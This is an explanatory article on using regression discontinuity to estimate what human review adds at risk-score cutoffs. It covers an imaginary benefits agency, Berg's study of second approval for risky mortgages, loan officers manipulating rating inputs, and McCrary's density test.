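# Measuring the effect of human review with regression discontinuity at risk-score cutoffs

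## How a score cutoff can reveal what human review changes

Regression discontinuity (RD) is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a rule that treats cases differently once a score, called the running variable, passes a fixed cutoff. An analyst compares cases just below the cutoff with cases just above it. These cases are nearly alike except for the treatment they get, so a sudden jump in results at the cutoff is evidence of the treatment's effect.

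The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced regression discontinuity in 1960. They used the test-score threshold for National Merit awards in the United States to estimate how an award affected a student's later scholarships and career plans. Few researchers adopted the method at first. *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression-Discontinuity Design* (Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw, 2001) gave it the formal basis that many analysts still use. The method has since spread to medicine, and *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) explains current practice to readers of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA).

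Many organisations create this kind of cutoff when they use an algorithm to score people's risk and send cases above a certain score to a member of staff. They usually hope that the person will catch the software's mistakes. The cutoff offers a way to test whether that happens without running an experiment.

An imaginary benefits agency uses software that gives every claim a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommends paying or refusing it. The recommendation takes effect automatically unless the score is 70 or higher, in which case an officer must read the file and make the final decision.

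### What the cutoff sets off, and what to measure

The trigger is whatever happens when a case's score crosses the cutoff. At the agency, it is mandatory review. A milder trigger is a flag that staff may act on or ignore. Some hospital alerts work this way, going off when a score calculated from vital signs passes a threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) describes RD as a natural way to evaluate them. The trigger can also be a change in the default recommendation. In that case, a person decides every case, and crossing the cutoff only changes the suggested answer, say from "release" to "detain".

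The jump at the cutoff measures different things in these two cases. Under mandatory review, a person is involved on only one side of the cutoff, so the jump measures the effect of adding that person. Under a default recommendation, a person decides on both sides, so the jump measures how much the recommendation changes their decisions. A large jump in the second case may only mean that officials defer to the software, which would not show that human oversight works.

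The choice of outcome matters just as much. The agency might ask whether review changes the decision, prevents an error, or reduces some later harm, such as households falling into debt. Review can do one of these without doing the next. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue for keeping risk score, decision and outcome separate for this reason, because a tool that predicts perfectly may change nothing if its users ignore it. They mention a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored suggestions about the best employment programme for each client. At the agency, review may correct an error without reducing later harm. For example, if an officer corrects a wrongful refusal that the claimant would have overturned on appeal a week later, the household's finances a year on will be much the same either way.

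Errors are harder to count than decisions because someone has to establish the right answer independently. The agency could audit a random sample of claims on both sides of the cutoff, using auditors who do not know which claims an officer saw. Later harm is also hard to measure when it is a selected outcome, meaning one observed only for cases decided one way. For example, Liu and colleagues point out that a bank never observes repayment on the loans it refused. If review changes which loans the bank grants, the default rate among granted loans can jump at the cutoff even though no borrower behaves differently.

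### Why reviewed and unreviewed cases do not compare

Comparing all reviewed claims with all unreviewed ones does not show what review changes, because the agency sends its most difficult claims to review.

A hypothetical example shows how badly a plain comparison of reviewed and unreviewed claims can mislead. Suppose that without review, the share of wrong decisions would rise steadily with the risk score, from 2% of claims at 0 to 12% at 100. Suppose also that claims are spread evenly over the scale, that only those scoring 70 or above are reviewed, and that review lowers their error rate by 2.5 percentage points. On average, 5.5% of decisions on unreviewed claims would be wrong, compared with 8.0% on reviewed claims. Review would therefore appear to raise the error rate by 2.5 points, even though it lowers the rate by that amount.

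Adjusting statistically for claimants' age, income or household type helps only to the extent that the agency has recorded whatever makes a claim difficult. The analyst also can't match reviewed and unreviewed claims on the score itself, because every claim scoring 85 was reviewed and none scoring 40 was. Reviewed and unreviewed claims have nearly the same score only around the cutoff.

### From the jump to an effect

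Each claim has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is whether the decision is wrong if an officer reviews the claim, and Y(0) is whether it is wrong if nobody does. The effect of review on that claim is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the agency either reviews a claim or does not.

Averages are easier to estimate. Let m₁(x) be the average of Y(1) among claims with score x, and m₀(x) the average of Y(0). We can estimate m₀ from the agency's records below 70, and m₁ from its records at 70 and above. The continuity assumption is that both averages change smoothly through the cutoff. Claims at 70.1 may be slightly riskier than claims at 69.9, but the error rate would not jump between the two if officers reviewed all claims or none.

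The rest follows quickly. As the score approaches 70 from below, the observed error rate approaches some value, and by continuity that value is m₀(70), the rate that claims at 70 would have had without review. Approaching from above gives m₁(70). With m(x) for the observed average at score x:

effect at 70 = m₁(70) − m₀(70) = lim(x↓70) m(x) − lim(x↑70) m(x)

The downward arrow means the score approaches the cutoff from above, and the upward arrow means it approaches from below. In the example, 9.0% of decisions are wrong just below 70 and 6.5% are wrong just above it, so the effect is −2.5 percentage points. Mandatory review therefore prevents about 25 errors per 1,000 claims scoring 70.

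That is a local effect, an average only for cases at the cutoff. The agency needs this figure to decide whether to move the cutoff to 69 or 71. It is a much weaker guide to whether to abolish review altogether, because the benefit of review at a score of 95 may be quite different, and extending the estimate that far requires extra assumptions.

The 25 is also a net figure. An override is a final human decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation, and when the only choices are to pay or to refuse, every override either corrects an error or creates one. If officers override 65 recommendations per 1,000 at the cutoff, they must be correcting 45 errors and creating 20, because only those numbers add to 65 and differ by 25. An agency would overrate its officers if it counted only overrides, and would miss the 20 claimants whom review harmed if it looked only at the net figure.

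This reasoning depends on the continuity assumption, which the data cannot establish. In an earlier working paper, *Evaluating the Effect of an Antidiscrimination Law using a Regression-Discontinuity Design* (1999), Hahn, Todd and Van der Klaauw constructed two models that fit the same observations equally well, one with a real treatment effect and one with none. In the agency's case, the alternative explanation is that the officers' review has no effect, and that claims scoring 70 or above would have had an error rate 2.5 points lower anyway. An analyst can reject that explanation only by assuming that, without review, the error rate would not jump at 70.

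This assumption is often reasonable because claimants' circumstances don't change abruptly at an arbitrary score. But if the agency also demands extra documents from everyone scoring 70 or more, it has a compound cutoff, and the 25 prevented errors are the combined effect of the officer's review and the extra documents. Manipulation, in which staff or claimants alter a score or its inputs to land on the side they prefer, is also a problem because it makes claims on either side of the cutoff no longer alike.

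A design is sharp when the cutoff alone determines which cases are treated, as it does at the agency. It is fuzzy when crossing the cutoff only changes the probability of treatment, and the analyst then has to account for cases that did not follow the rule.

Some studies of risk tools described as "regression discontinuity" use a date rather than a score as the running variable. They therefore estimate how introducing or altering a tool affected cases in general, rather than how crossing a score cutoff affects a case. Examples include *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) and *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025).

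### Estimating the jump

No agency has enough claims at exactly 70, so the analyst has to use claims with scores above and below it. The bandwidth is how far from 70 a claim's score can be for the claim to be included in the estimate.

Subtracting the average error rate in a band on one side of the cutoff from the average on the other side understates the benefit of review in the example. Claims from 65 to 70 average 8.75% wrong and claims from 70 to 75 average 6.75%, a difference of 2.0 points instead of the true 2.5. With bands ten points wide, the difference shrinks to 1.5. The underlying risk rises with the score, which hides part of the benefit. Schuessler, Sverdrup and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* against treating RD as a small randomised trial at the threshold, because the running variable usually predicts the outcome,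 often strongly. Some analysts do compare plain averages near the cutoff, but they must assume that the score is unrelated to the outcome within the chosen window. That assumption is hard to justify for a risk score outside a very narrow window, because the score is designed to predict bad outcomes.

The standard remedy is local linear estimation. The analyst fits one straight line to the claims within the bandwidth below 70 and another to those above. The estimate is the gap between the two lines at 70. Because the invented error rates follow straight lines, the method recovers 9.0% and 6.5% exactly, whatever the bandwidth. Real error rates curve, so a straight line fits them badly over a wide bandwidth, and the estimate may be precise but wrong. A narrow bandwidth reduces this bias but makes the estimate more sensitive to chance.

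In *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a review of the methods, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021) recommend fitting a straight line on each side of the cutoff by default, and note that analysts often give more weight to cases nearer the cutoff. They recommend choosing the bandwidth with a formula, typically one that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, because results are often sensitive to the bandwidth and analysts who chose it freely could keep adjusting it until they found an effect. They advise against fitting elaborate curves to the entire range of scores, because such curves are least reliable at their ends, and both curves end at the cutoff.

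They also warn that a bandwidth chosen by that formula allows a little bias in exchange for precision, but the usual confidence interval is calculated as if there were no bias. By their rough calculation, an interval meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time may do so only about 80% of the time. The correction they favour estimates the bias, subtracts it, and widens the interval to account for the added uncertainty from that estimate.

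Risk tools often produce whole-number scores, which cause another problem. With a bandwidth of ten, the agency would have only ten distinct scores below the cutoff, 60 to 69, even if thousands of claims shared each one. The effective sample for fitting the lines is then closer to the number of distinct scores than to the number of claims. The analyst must also extend the lower line from 69 to 70, where there are no unreviewed claims. If the software computes a finer score and applies the rule to it before rounding, the analyst should ask for the unrounded score.

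### Checking the comparison

Analysts look for signs that the continuity assumption has failed, but no test can prove that it holds, because nobody observes what would have happened at scores above 70 without review.

The main check is covariate balance. The analyst repeats the procedure but replaces the outcome with a characteristic fixed before the score took effect, such as the claimant's age. Review cannot have changed anyone's age, so a jump in average age at a score of 70 would mean that the two groups differ for some other reason. Cattaneo and Titiunik, in the JAMA guide, illustrate this with a study of 156,028 emergency patients whose doctors were much more likely to order a contrast scan of the lungs once a blood marker passed a cutoff. Across the full sample, patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below about 50, so any comparison of the two groups'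 kidney function would also have reflected their difference in age. Near the cutoff, the age gap was much smaller.

A placebo check is a test for an effect where there should be none. One way to do this is to test an outcome that the treatment could not plausibly affect. In a study of Head Start, the American programme for young children from poor families, the economists Jens Ludwig and Douglas Miller found no jump in child deaths from causes that the programme could not have affected. Another way is to test a false cutoff. The agency's analyst might test for a jump at 60, using only claims below 70, and for one at 80, using only claims above 70, so that the real change at 70 does not affect either test. If errors also appear to jump at 60, the apparent effect probably comes from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship.

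Analysts also vary the bandwidth, drop the cases closest to the cutoff to see whether the estimate depends on them, and run a density test, which checks whether the number of cases jumps at the cutoff. With only a few hundred claims near 70, quite large differences in age or income could go undetected, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the groups are balanced. The 2021 review by Cattaneo and Titiunik suggests that it may be better to reverse the test and presume that the groups differ unless there is evidence that they are similar.

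### How many cases it takes

RD needs far more data than a randomised trial of the same treatment. In a trial, chance decides which cases get reviewed, so review is unrelated to the score. In RD, the score determines which cases get reviewed, so the two rise together and their effects are harder to separate. NCEE's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report from the research arm of the US Department of Education, cites a 1972 result that RD needs 2.75 times the sample of a trial for the same precision when scores follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff. Using data from four published education studies, Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, estimated a larger multiple of 9 to 17, mainly because bandwidth selection discards cases far from the cutoff.

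The benefits agency would do no better. A trial would need about 3,600 claims, half of them reviewed, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 9.0% to 6.5% at the usual 5% significance level. RD needs more claims for two reasons. First, it estimates the error rate at the cutoff from the end of a fitted line, and when scores are spread evenly, that estimate has four times the variance of a simple average. This raises the requirement to about 14,400 claims within the bandwidth. Second, if the bandwidth runs from 60 to 80, only a fifth of all claims fall inside it, so the agency needs about 72,000 claims in total, twenty times as many as the trial.

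Published work often falls short of this standard. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 64 analyses in political science and found that only 22% had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The agency's 25 errors per 1,000 come to a little under 0.1 standard deviations, and only 17% of the analyses had even a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. An agency handling 5,000 claims a year would need more than fourteen years of records to reach 72,000 claims, so finding no jump in the first year would not justify dismissing the officers.

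## A bank that required a second approval for risky mortgages

A large European bank had a rule much like the imaginary benefits agency's. Its loan officers could approve most mortgages alone, but applications that looked risky on paper also needed a risk manager's approval. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, the economist Tobias Berg (2015) used the cutoff to estimate that the second approval reduced default rates by more than half. Berg's January 2014 draft describes the procedure and estimates in detail.

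The loan officer entered the applicant's income and debts, the loan amount requested and the value of the property. From these, the bank's software calculated a rating, from 1 (safest) to 12 (riskiest), and a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the property's value. These two numbers determined whether the application was green, yellow or red. The loan officer could approve a green application alone, while a yellow one also needed a risk manager's approval. The bank automatically refused red applications, which were those rated 9 or worse. Berg excluded these, which made up less than 1% of the total, and kept 76,372 applications from February 2008 to September 2011, of which 67,860 were green and 8,512 were yellow.

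Until April 2009, an application was yellow only if the loan exceeded the property's value, which could happen when the bank also financed taxes and broker fees. In May 2009 the bank extended review to ratings 6 to 8 where the loan was between 90% and 100% of the property's value, and to rating 8 where it was between 72% and 90%.

The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the electronic file, questioned the loan officer by phone or email, and usually decided within a day or two. Each covered particular branches and so dealt with the same loan officers repeatedly. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, but paid risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible for defaults. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed. In one example from the draft, a risk manager turned down a couple who wanted to buy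 an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed. In another, a risk manager approved a couple with temporary jobs and no savings after asking for their CVs and seeing that their job prospects were good.

### The fall in defaults at a rating of 5.5

Berg counted a loan as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 days behind or the bank judged repayment unlikely. 3.18% of yellow loans defaulted, compared with 2.81% of green ones. Yellow applicants had much worse ratings to begin with and wanted to borrow more relative to the value of their homes, so their higher default rate is not evidence that review did harm.

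The bank's rules created several cutoffs. Berg concentrated on the one between ratings 5 and 6, which he placed at 5.5, using applications after May 2009 for loans of 90% to 100% of the property's value. This group contained 14,659 applications, of which 6,212 became loans. He distrusted the cutoff at a loan-to-value ratio of 100% because people who ask to borrow more than a home is worth probably differ from those who don't, and because a small change in the loan amount can move an application across it. He also checked with the bank's staff that the 5.5 cutoff affected only review. If it had also affected the interest rate, for example, it would have been a compound cutoff.

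Default rates for loans of 90% to 100% of the property's value were as follows.

| Rating | February 2008 to April 2009 | May 2009 to September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 5.26% (no review) | 3.42% (no review) |
| 5 | 9.36% (no review) | 4.36% (no review) |
| 6 | 14.15% (no review) | 2.54% (review) |
| 7 | 17.44% (no review) | 3.46% (review) |
| 8 | 15.97% (no review) | 4.84% (review) |

Before the rule changed, loans rated 6 defaulted more often than loans rated 5, as one would expect. Afterwards they defaulted less often.

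Berg estimated the jump with a logistic regression, a method suited to yes-or-no outcomes. He used the 4,013 loans within two rating notches of 5.5 and fitted a separate trend on each side of the cutoff. The odds ratio was 0.34, meaning that review reduced the odds of default (loans that default divided by loans that do not) by about two-thirds. At rating 5, where the default rate was 4.36%, this reduction would lower the rate by about 2.8 percentage points, to roughly 1.5%. The plain gap between ratings 5 and 6 in the table is only 1.8 points because it does not account for the underlying rise in risk.

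The estimate is imprecise. The statistics in the draft imply a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.15 to 0.79, so the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 21% to 85%.

The rule changed in May 2009, so Berg could check the result with a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change in default rates for loans that became subject to review with the change for loans whose treatment stayed the same. For example, the odds of default at rating 6 fell by 84% after the rule change, while at rating 5, where review was never required, they fell by 56%. The odds at rating 6 were therefore about 0.36 times what they would have been if they had fallen by the same percentage as at rating 5. Across all 31,603 loans, Berg's estimate of this ratio was 0.41, with an implied interval of about 0.28 to 0.61.

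This method assumes that, without the new rule, the odds of default would have changed in the same proportion in both groups. Berg found no difference in the groups' trends over the five quarters before the change. But the odds of default roughly halved even among loans that the rule did not affect, and an economic recovery might have helped the riskier borrowers more than the others. The RD estimate avoids that problem because it compares loans made in the same period. The difference-in-differences estimate is more precise, but it is an average over every rating that became subject to review, not a local effect at 5.5.

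### A rating with only a few values

The bank's whole-number ratings weaken the RD estimate. Within two notches of the 5.5 cutoff, the only ratings are 4 and 5 below it and 6 and 7 above it, so the analyst must draw each line through two points and extend it half a notch to the cutoff.

Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, show that if the relationship between score and outcome can take any shape between the two score values nearest the cutoff, the data are consistent with any effect, however large the sample. An analyst can narrow the range of possible effects only by assuming a limit on how sharply the curve bends.

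Their method sets a limit, K, on the size of the curve's second derivative. Between two ratings one notch apart, the curve can then differ from the straight line joining them by at most K/8, a distance called S here. Extending that line half a notch beyond the two ratings can produce an error of up to 3S. The estimated jump uses two such lines, so it can be wrong by up to 6S. If S were 0.1 percentage points for Berg's default rates, the error could be at most 0.6 points, and most of the 2.8-point fall would remain. If S were 0.5 points, the error could reach 3 points, enough to account for the whole fall.

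Kolesár and Rothe widen the confidence interval to allow for the largest error that K permits, and they recommend reporting results for several values of K. The analyst has to choose those values from knowledge of the subject, because the data can show that a value is too low but not that it is high enough.

The figures from before May 2009 are the strongest support for Berg's finding. If something about the rating scale made loans rated 6 safer than loans rated 5, default rates should have fallen between those ratings in the earlier period too, but they rose by almost 5 points. The draft also reports similar or larger falls with narrower and wider windows and with more elaborate curves, but some of these checks are hard to interpret. A one-notch window leaves only one whole-number rating on each side, which is not enough to estimate a slope, and ratings 6, 7 and 8 are too few to determine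 a separate cubic curve. Unless Berg had a finer version of the rating, those results depend on further assumptions.

When a score takes only a few values, many economists have calculated the margin of error by treating all cases with the same score as a cluster. Kolesár and Rothe tested this method on the wages of 170,693 American men, using an imaginary treatment that began at age 40 and so had no effect. When they fitted quadratic curves to men within five years of 40, the clustered 95% intervals were too narrow and included zero only about 60% of the time, while ordinary intervals included it 93% to 96% of the time.

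Berg clustered by bank branch instead, which accounts for the dependence between loans that share staff and a local economy. The theory for clustering this way in RD is still incomplete. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with Clustered Data* (2026) notes that an earlier proof required clusters of equal size, each entirely on one side of the cutoff. Bank branches that handle both green and yellow applications don't meet the second condition.

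### Defaults that the bank could not observe

Berg could observe default only for loans the bank granted, which came from 43% of green applications and 28% of yellow ones. In the rest, the bank refused the loan or the applicant did not take up its offer, perhaps often because another bank had made a better one. So even at the cutoff, Berg was comparing borrowers who got a loan after passing review with borrowers who got one without it, and these are different groups.

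Let D be 1 if an applicant would default on a loan. Let G(1) be 1 if the bank would grant the loan with review, and G(0) be 1 if it would grant it without. Among applicants at the cutoff, and assuming that review does not change D for anyone, the jump is:

P(D = 1 | G(1) = 1) − P(D = 1 | G(0) = 1)

At the bank, the jump probably occurred because review kept out some risky loans rather than because it changed any borrower's risk. The cutoff did not affect the interest rate, and neither the loan officer nor the risk manager monitored borrowers afterwards.

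The default rate would not have fallen if risk managers had refused applications at random, so the missing loans must have been riskier than the rest, including others with the same rating. Adjusting for borrowers' age, spare income and other recorded details changed the odds ratio only from 0.34 to 0.31. This suggests that review caught problems those details don't cover, such as the cost of repairing an old house.

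The default rate among the missing loans depends on how many there were. Suppose that without review the bank would make 900 loans at the cutoff and 45 (5%) would default, and that review halves the default rate to 2.5%. If review removes a third of the loans, the remaining 600 produce 15 defaults, so the other 30 defaults must have been among the 300 removed loans, a rate of 10%. If review removes only a fifth, the remaining 720 produce 18 defaults, so the other 27 must have been among the 180 removed loans, a rate of 15%.

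The January 2014 draft mixes these two calculations. Based on the fall from 43% to 28%, a footnote assumes that review removed a third of loans, which implies a default rate of 10% among rejected loans. The main text gives 15%, which would follow if review removed a fifth of loans, roughly the share of applications that risk managers turned down. Neither share comes from applications at the cutoff. The 43% and 28% are for all green and all yellow applications, which differed in many ways besides review.

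The difference between the two default rates matters for judging whether the bank gained. Berg converted the 15% rate, which covers two years, to about 7.5% a year, compared that with a typical profit margin of about 1%, and concluded that the rejected loans would very likely have lost money. But a bank recovers much of a defaulted mortgage by selling the property, and this bank expected to recover about 69% on yellow applications. After those recoveries, expected losses would be about 2.3% a year at the higher default rate and 1.5% at the lower one. Both exceed the margin, but the lower figure leaves much less room for error. Even at the higher rate, 85% of the borrowers excluded by review would not have defaulted within two years.

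In slides for a *Session on "Risk Management"*, the banking economist Bob DeYoung raised further doubts about how far Berg's result extends. The bank tightened its rule during a downturn, when mortgage defaults were very high. DeYoung asked why it had not done so during the preceding expansion, and suggested that extra review may not be worthwhile in good times. He also noted that the study did not show what happened to the bank's earnings, growth or mix of loans.

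Review might also have made some borrowers safer, for example by prompting them to borrow less. A method that the economist David Lee introduced in 2009, and that *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends, puts limits on the size of this effect. Here it requires assuming that review never leads the bank to make a loan it would otherwise have refused. In the example where a third of loans disappear, 600 borrowers would get a loan with or without review. They account for 15 defaults with review, and could account for anywhere from none to all of the 45 defaults without it. Review could therefore have prevented up to 30 defaults among these borrowers, caused up to 15, or had no effect.

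The missing outcomes of rejected loans are difficult to infer from granted loans with the same recorded characteristics when the person deciding knows more than the data contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that an exact answer then requires assuming that, among applicants with the same recorded details, those who got loans were no safer than those who did not. That assumption is implausible here because the risk managers asked for CVs and phoned loan officers with questions.

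Looking only at the outcomes of granted loans could also mislead the bank about its rating system. After May 2009, loans rated 6 defaulted less often than loans rated 5. The bank might conclude that applicants rated 6 were safer and abolish the review, even though the review was the reason those loans defaulted less often. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that tests of a predictive model on such data measure its accuracy only for the cases that earlier decisions let through.

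### Rejection and the expectation of review

Risk managers could improve the pool of loans by refusing bad ones. A loan officer who knew that a risk manager would read the file might also drop a weak application, or investigate it more carefully, before the review. Both responses start at the cutoff, so the jump there measures their combined effect.

If the benefit comes from risk managers refusing loans, the bank needs skilled managers who read every risky file. If it comes mainly from loan officers expecting review, the bank might get much of it by reviewing a random sample.

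Berg leaned towards the expectation of review as the explanation. His title refers to the "devil's advocate", who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. In slides for a talk in Chicago in May 2014, he noted that this official knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives, and that his presence was enough to enforce good behaviour, so candidates rarely failed. He thought risk managers played a similar role and cited their high approval rate as support. DeYoung put more weight on refusals, describing risk managers as people banks pay to "weed out the mistakes".

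Neither the approval rate nor the number of loans granted settles the question. Refusing one application in five would halve the default rate if 15% of the refused loans would have defaulted, so refusals alone could explain the entire fall. If yellow applications had differed from green ones only in the refusals, the bank would have granted about 34% of them (80% of 43%), but it granted only 28%. Loan officers may have dropped the weakest cases themselves, or yellow applicants may have been less likely to end up with a loan for other reasons.

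Berg tested two other explanations for the fall in defaults. If risk managers helped because they were more experienced, review should have made more difference for inexperienced loan officers. If loan officers were going easy on long-standing customers, review should have made more difference for those customers. He found neither pattern and concluded that the two employees' opposing incentives were responsible. But the test was weak, because the results are consistent with review's effect, measured as an odds ratio, being anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6 times as large for experienced officers as for inexperienced ones. Even a clearer result would not have separated the effect of refusing loans from the effect of officers expecting review, because opposing incentives could work through either.

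A randomised trial can separate the effect of seeing a score from the effect of expecting one. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports such a trial at a Colombian bank that lent to small businesses. Committees there decided on loans using information that loan officers had collected. Some applications reached the committee without a credit score and others with one. For a third group, the committee had to record a decision before seeing the score, knowing it would appear immediately afterwards. Scores made committees more likely to reach a decision instead of passing the case to a manager or sending the loan officer for more information. In the third group, 75% of that improvement came before the committee saw the score, which means it came from expecting the score. Committees almost never changed their decisions afterwards.

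The mortgage bank could have run a similar test by telling loan officers that a risk manager might read any yellow application, then randomly exempting half of these applications from review once the officers had finished them. Comparing exempt applications just above the cutoff with green ones just below it would show the effect of expecting possible review. Comparing exempt applications with reviewed ones would show what the risk manager's judgement added. But loan officers would soon learn that only half of yellow applications were reviewed, so the trial might understate the effect of expecting certain review.

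Expecting review can also make staff behave worse. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examines 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks, where loan officers knew in advance whether a colleague would have to approve a rating. When approval was required, loan officers proposed ratings that were on average about 0.2 notches higher on an eight-point scale. Reviewers reversed only about an eighth of this inflation. More experienced loan officers tended to inflate their answers about matters such as the quality of a firm's management, which reviewers were less likely to correct.

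Brown and colleagues suggest that their findings differ from Berg's because loan officers have much more discretion in rating a small business than in rating a mortgage applicant. Their evidence is also weaker than Berg's, because they had no score cutoff and relied largely on comparing banks that reviewed nearly every rating with banks that reviewed almost none. Only one bank had many reviewed ratings and many unreviewed ones. When they accounted for the loan officer's experience and gender at that bank, the estimated inflation fell to about 0.09 notches and could not be distinguished from chance.

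## Loan officers who change the inputs until the score passes

Berg's mortgage study would be misleading if loan officers had altered ratings to avoid review. He had reason to worry about this because he, Puri and Rocholl had already found loan officers at a major European bank changing customers' details until consumer loans passed a cutoff (*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, 2013).

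The bank rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically refused any rated worse than a fixed cutoff. Loan officers could not override a refusal, but they could change the inputs and request a new rating as often as they liked. The bank's official records kept only the last rating request, or scoring trial, for each application. A little-used risk management system stored every trial, though loan officers generally did not know that it did. The system held 442,255 trials for 242,011 applications made between May 2008 and June 2010.

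Loan officers could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Improving a rating by one notch raised the fee for a loan by only about 5%, so loan officers had most to gain from changing a rating when it moved an application past the cutoff and earned them the whole fee.

In one case from May 2009, when the worst acceptable rating was 11, a customer with debts of €23,000 applied for a €4,000 loan and was rated 12. The loan officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, which didn't change the rating, and then cut the recorded debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer rejected that version and tried debts of €19,000, which produced a 12, then went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The last three trials took less than 90 seconds.

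### Extra trials and defaults

In January 2009 the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the European economy, but it left loan officers' sales targets unchanged. The average number of trials depended on the first rating as follows.

| First rating | Before January 2009 | From January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 (pass) | 1.93 (pass) |
| 12 | 1.93 (pass) | 2.76 (fail) |
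| 14 | 2.09 (pass) | 2.58 (fail) |
| 15 | 3.23 (fail) | 2.73 (fail) |

When the cutoff changed, the jump in trials moved with it. Berg and his co-authors used RD with the first rating as the running variable and estimated that applications just on the failing side had about 29% to 43% more trials than those just on the passing side, depending on the method. About 35,400 applications failed at first, and about 16% of them eventually passed.

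Some of the extra trials may have been honest corrections, but the default rates suggest that many were not. Before the change, loans with a final rating of 14 defaulted within a year 12.1% of the time if they had taken more than two trials, and 7.1% of the time otherwise. After the change, the gap appeared at a rating of 11, where the rates were 10.1% and 7.8%. There was no consistent gap at better ratings. Honest corrections should make ratings more accurate, so they would not explain why loans with many trials defaulted more often than others with the same rating, or why this happened only at the cutoff. The true gap may be larger, because the group with few trials includes loans that officers pushed through on the second trial.

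Defaults were also more common when the trials followed each other quickly and when the officer had reduced the customer's recorded debts or costs. Increases in income or assets did not predict default. An officer can reduce recorded debts or costs by leaving an item out, but needs documents to add income or assets.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) reports that manipulation of inputs was widespread and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Low-performing loan officers manipulated more towards the end of the year. Other evidence also suggests that pay is a cause. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied an experiment in which another lender switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Loan originations rose by 31% and default rates by 28%.

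### Why altered scores break the comparison

The consumer bank refused applications that failed the cutoff instead of sending them to human review. But a mortgage officer paid by volume has a similar reason to keep an application away from a risk manager who might reject it.

Suppose a bank has 1,600 applications close to a cutoff, 800 on the reviewed side and 800 on the unreviewed side. It grants them all, review has no effect, and 2.5% default on each side. Now suppose loan officers alter the inputs of 200 other, riskier applications so that they also land close to the cutoff on the unreviewed side, and 15% of these default. That side now has 1,000 loans and 50 defaults, a rate of 5%. An analyst would wrongly conclude that review had halved the default rate.

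The continuity assumption fails because default rates would jump at the cutoff even without review. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. A narrower bandwidth could increase the bias, because the altered applications are concentrated next to the cutoff.

### Who can manipulate a score

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) distinguishes partial from complete manipulation. In partial manipulation, people influence the score but chance also affects it. For example, a student can study harder for an exam but can't choose between 59 and 60 marks. Partial manipulation usually does no harm to RD because chance still determines who lands just above the cutoff, whereas complete control over the score usually does harm.

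The person being scored often has only partial control over the score. A loan applicant might repay a credit card before applying, but probably does not know the bank's formula. The worker who enters the data has more control. At the consumer bank, officers saw each new rating immediately and could try again with different inputs, which gave them nearly complete control over borderline cases.

Reviewers can also move cases across the cutoff, sometimes with good intentions. At the imaginary benefits agency, an officer reviewing a claim with a score of 72 might correct the claimant's income, and the software would then recalculate the score as 66. If the agency keeps only the new score, its records will show a reviewed claim below the cutoff of 70. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, stress that what economists call manipulation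 need not involve wrongdoing. Hospital scores can even change because of the treatment itself.

A manager can cause the same problem without changing any score, by choosing the cutoff after seeing the cases. If the manager notices a cluster of worrying claims at 68 and lowers the cutoff to include them, the claims on either side will differ even before review. A log of scoring trials would not reveal this, so the analyst needs to know when and why the manager chose the cutoff. The consumer bank moved its cutoff to 11 because of the state of the economy, which is much less troubling than moving it because of particular applicants.

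### The density test

McCrary illustrates the density test with a doctor who randomly assigns patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give the patients in room A a drug and those in room B a placebo. If patients find out and want the drug, some will move to room A, and it will become crowded. Similarly, if loan officers move applications across the cutoff to escape review, unusually many applications will fall just on the unreviewed side.

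McCrary's test starts with a histogram of the scores, with narrow bars that don't cross the cutoff. It then fits a smooth line to the heights of the bars on each side and compares the two lines at the cutoff. The result is the difference between the logarithms of their heights there. If the heights were 1,000 applications on one side and 800 on the other, the result would be about 0.22. McCrary tried the test on the US House of Representatives. He found no jump at 50% in the Democratic share of the vote in elections, which parties can't control precisely, but strong evidence of a jump in votes on bills, where members can coordinate.

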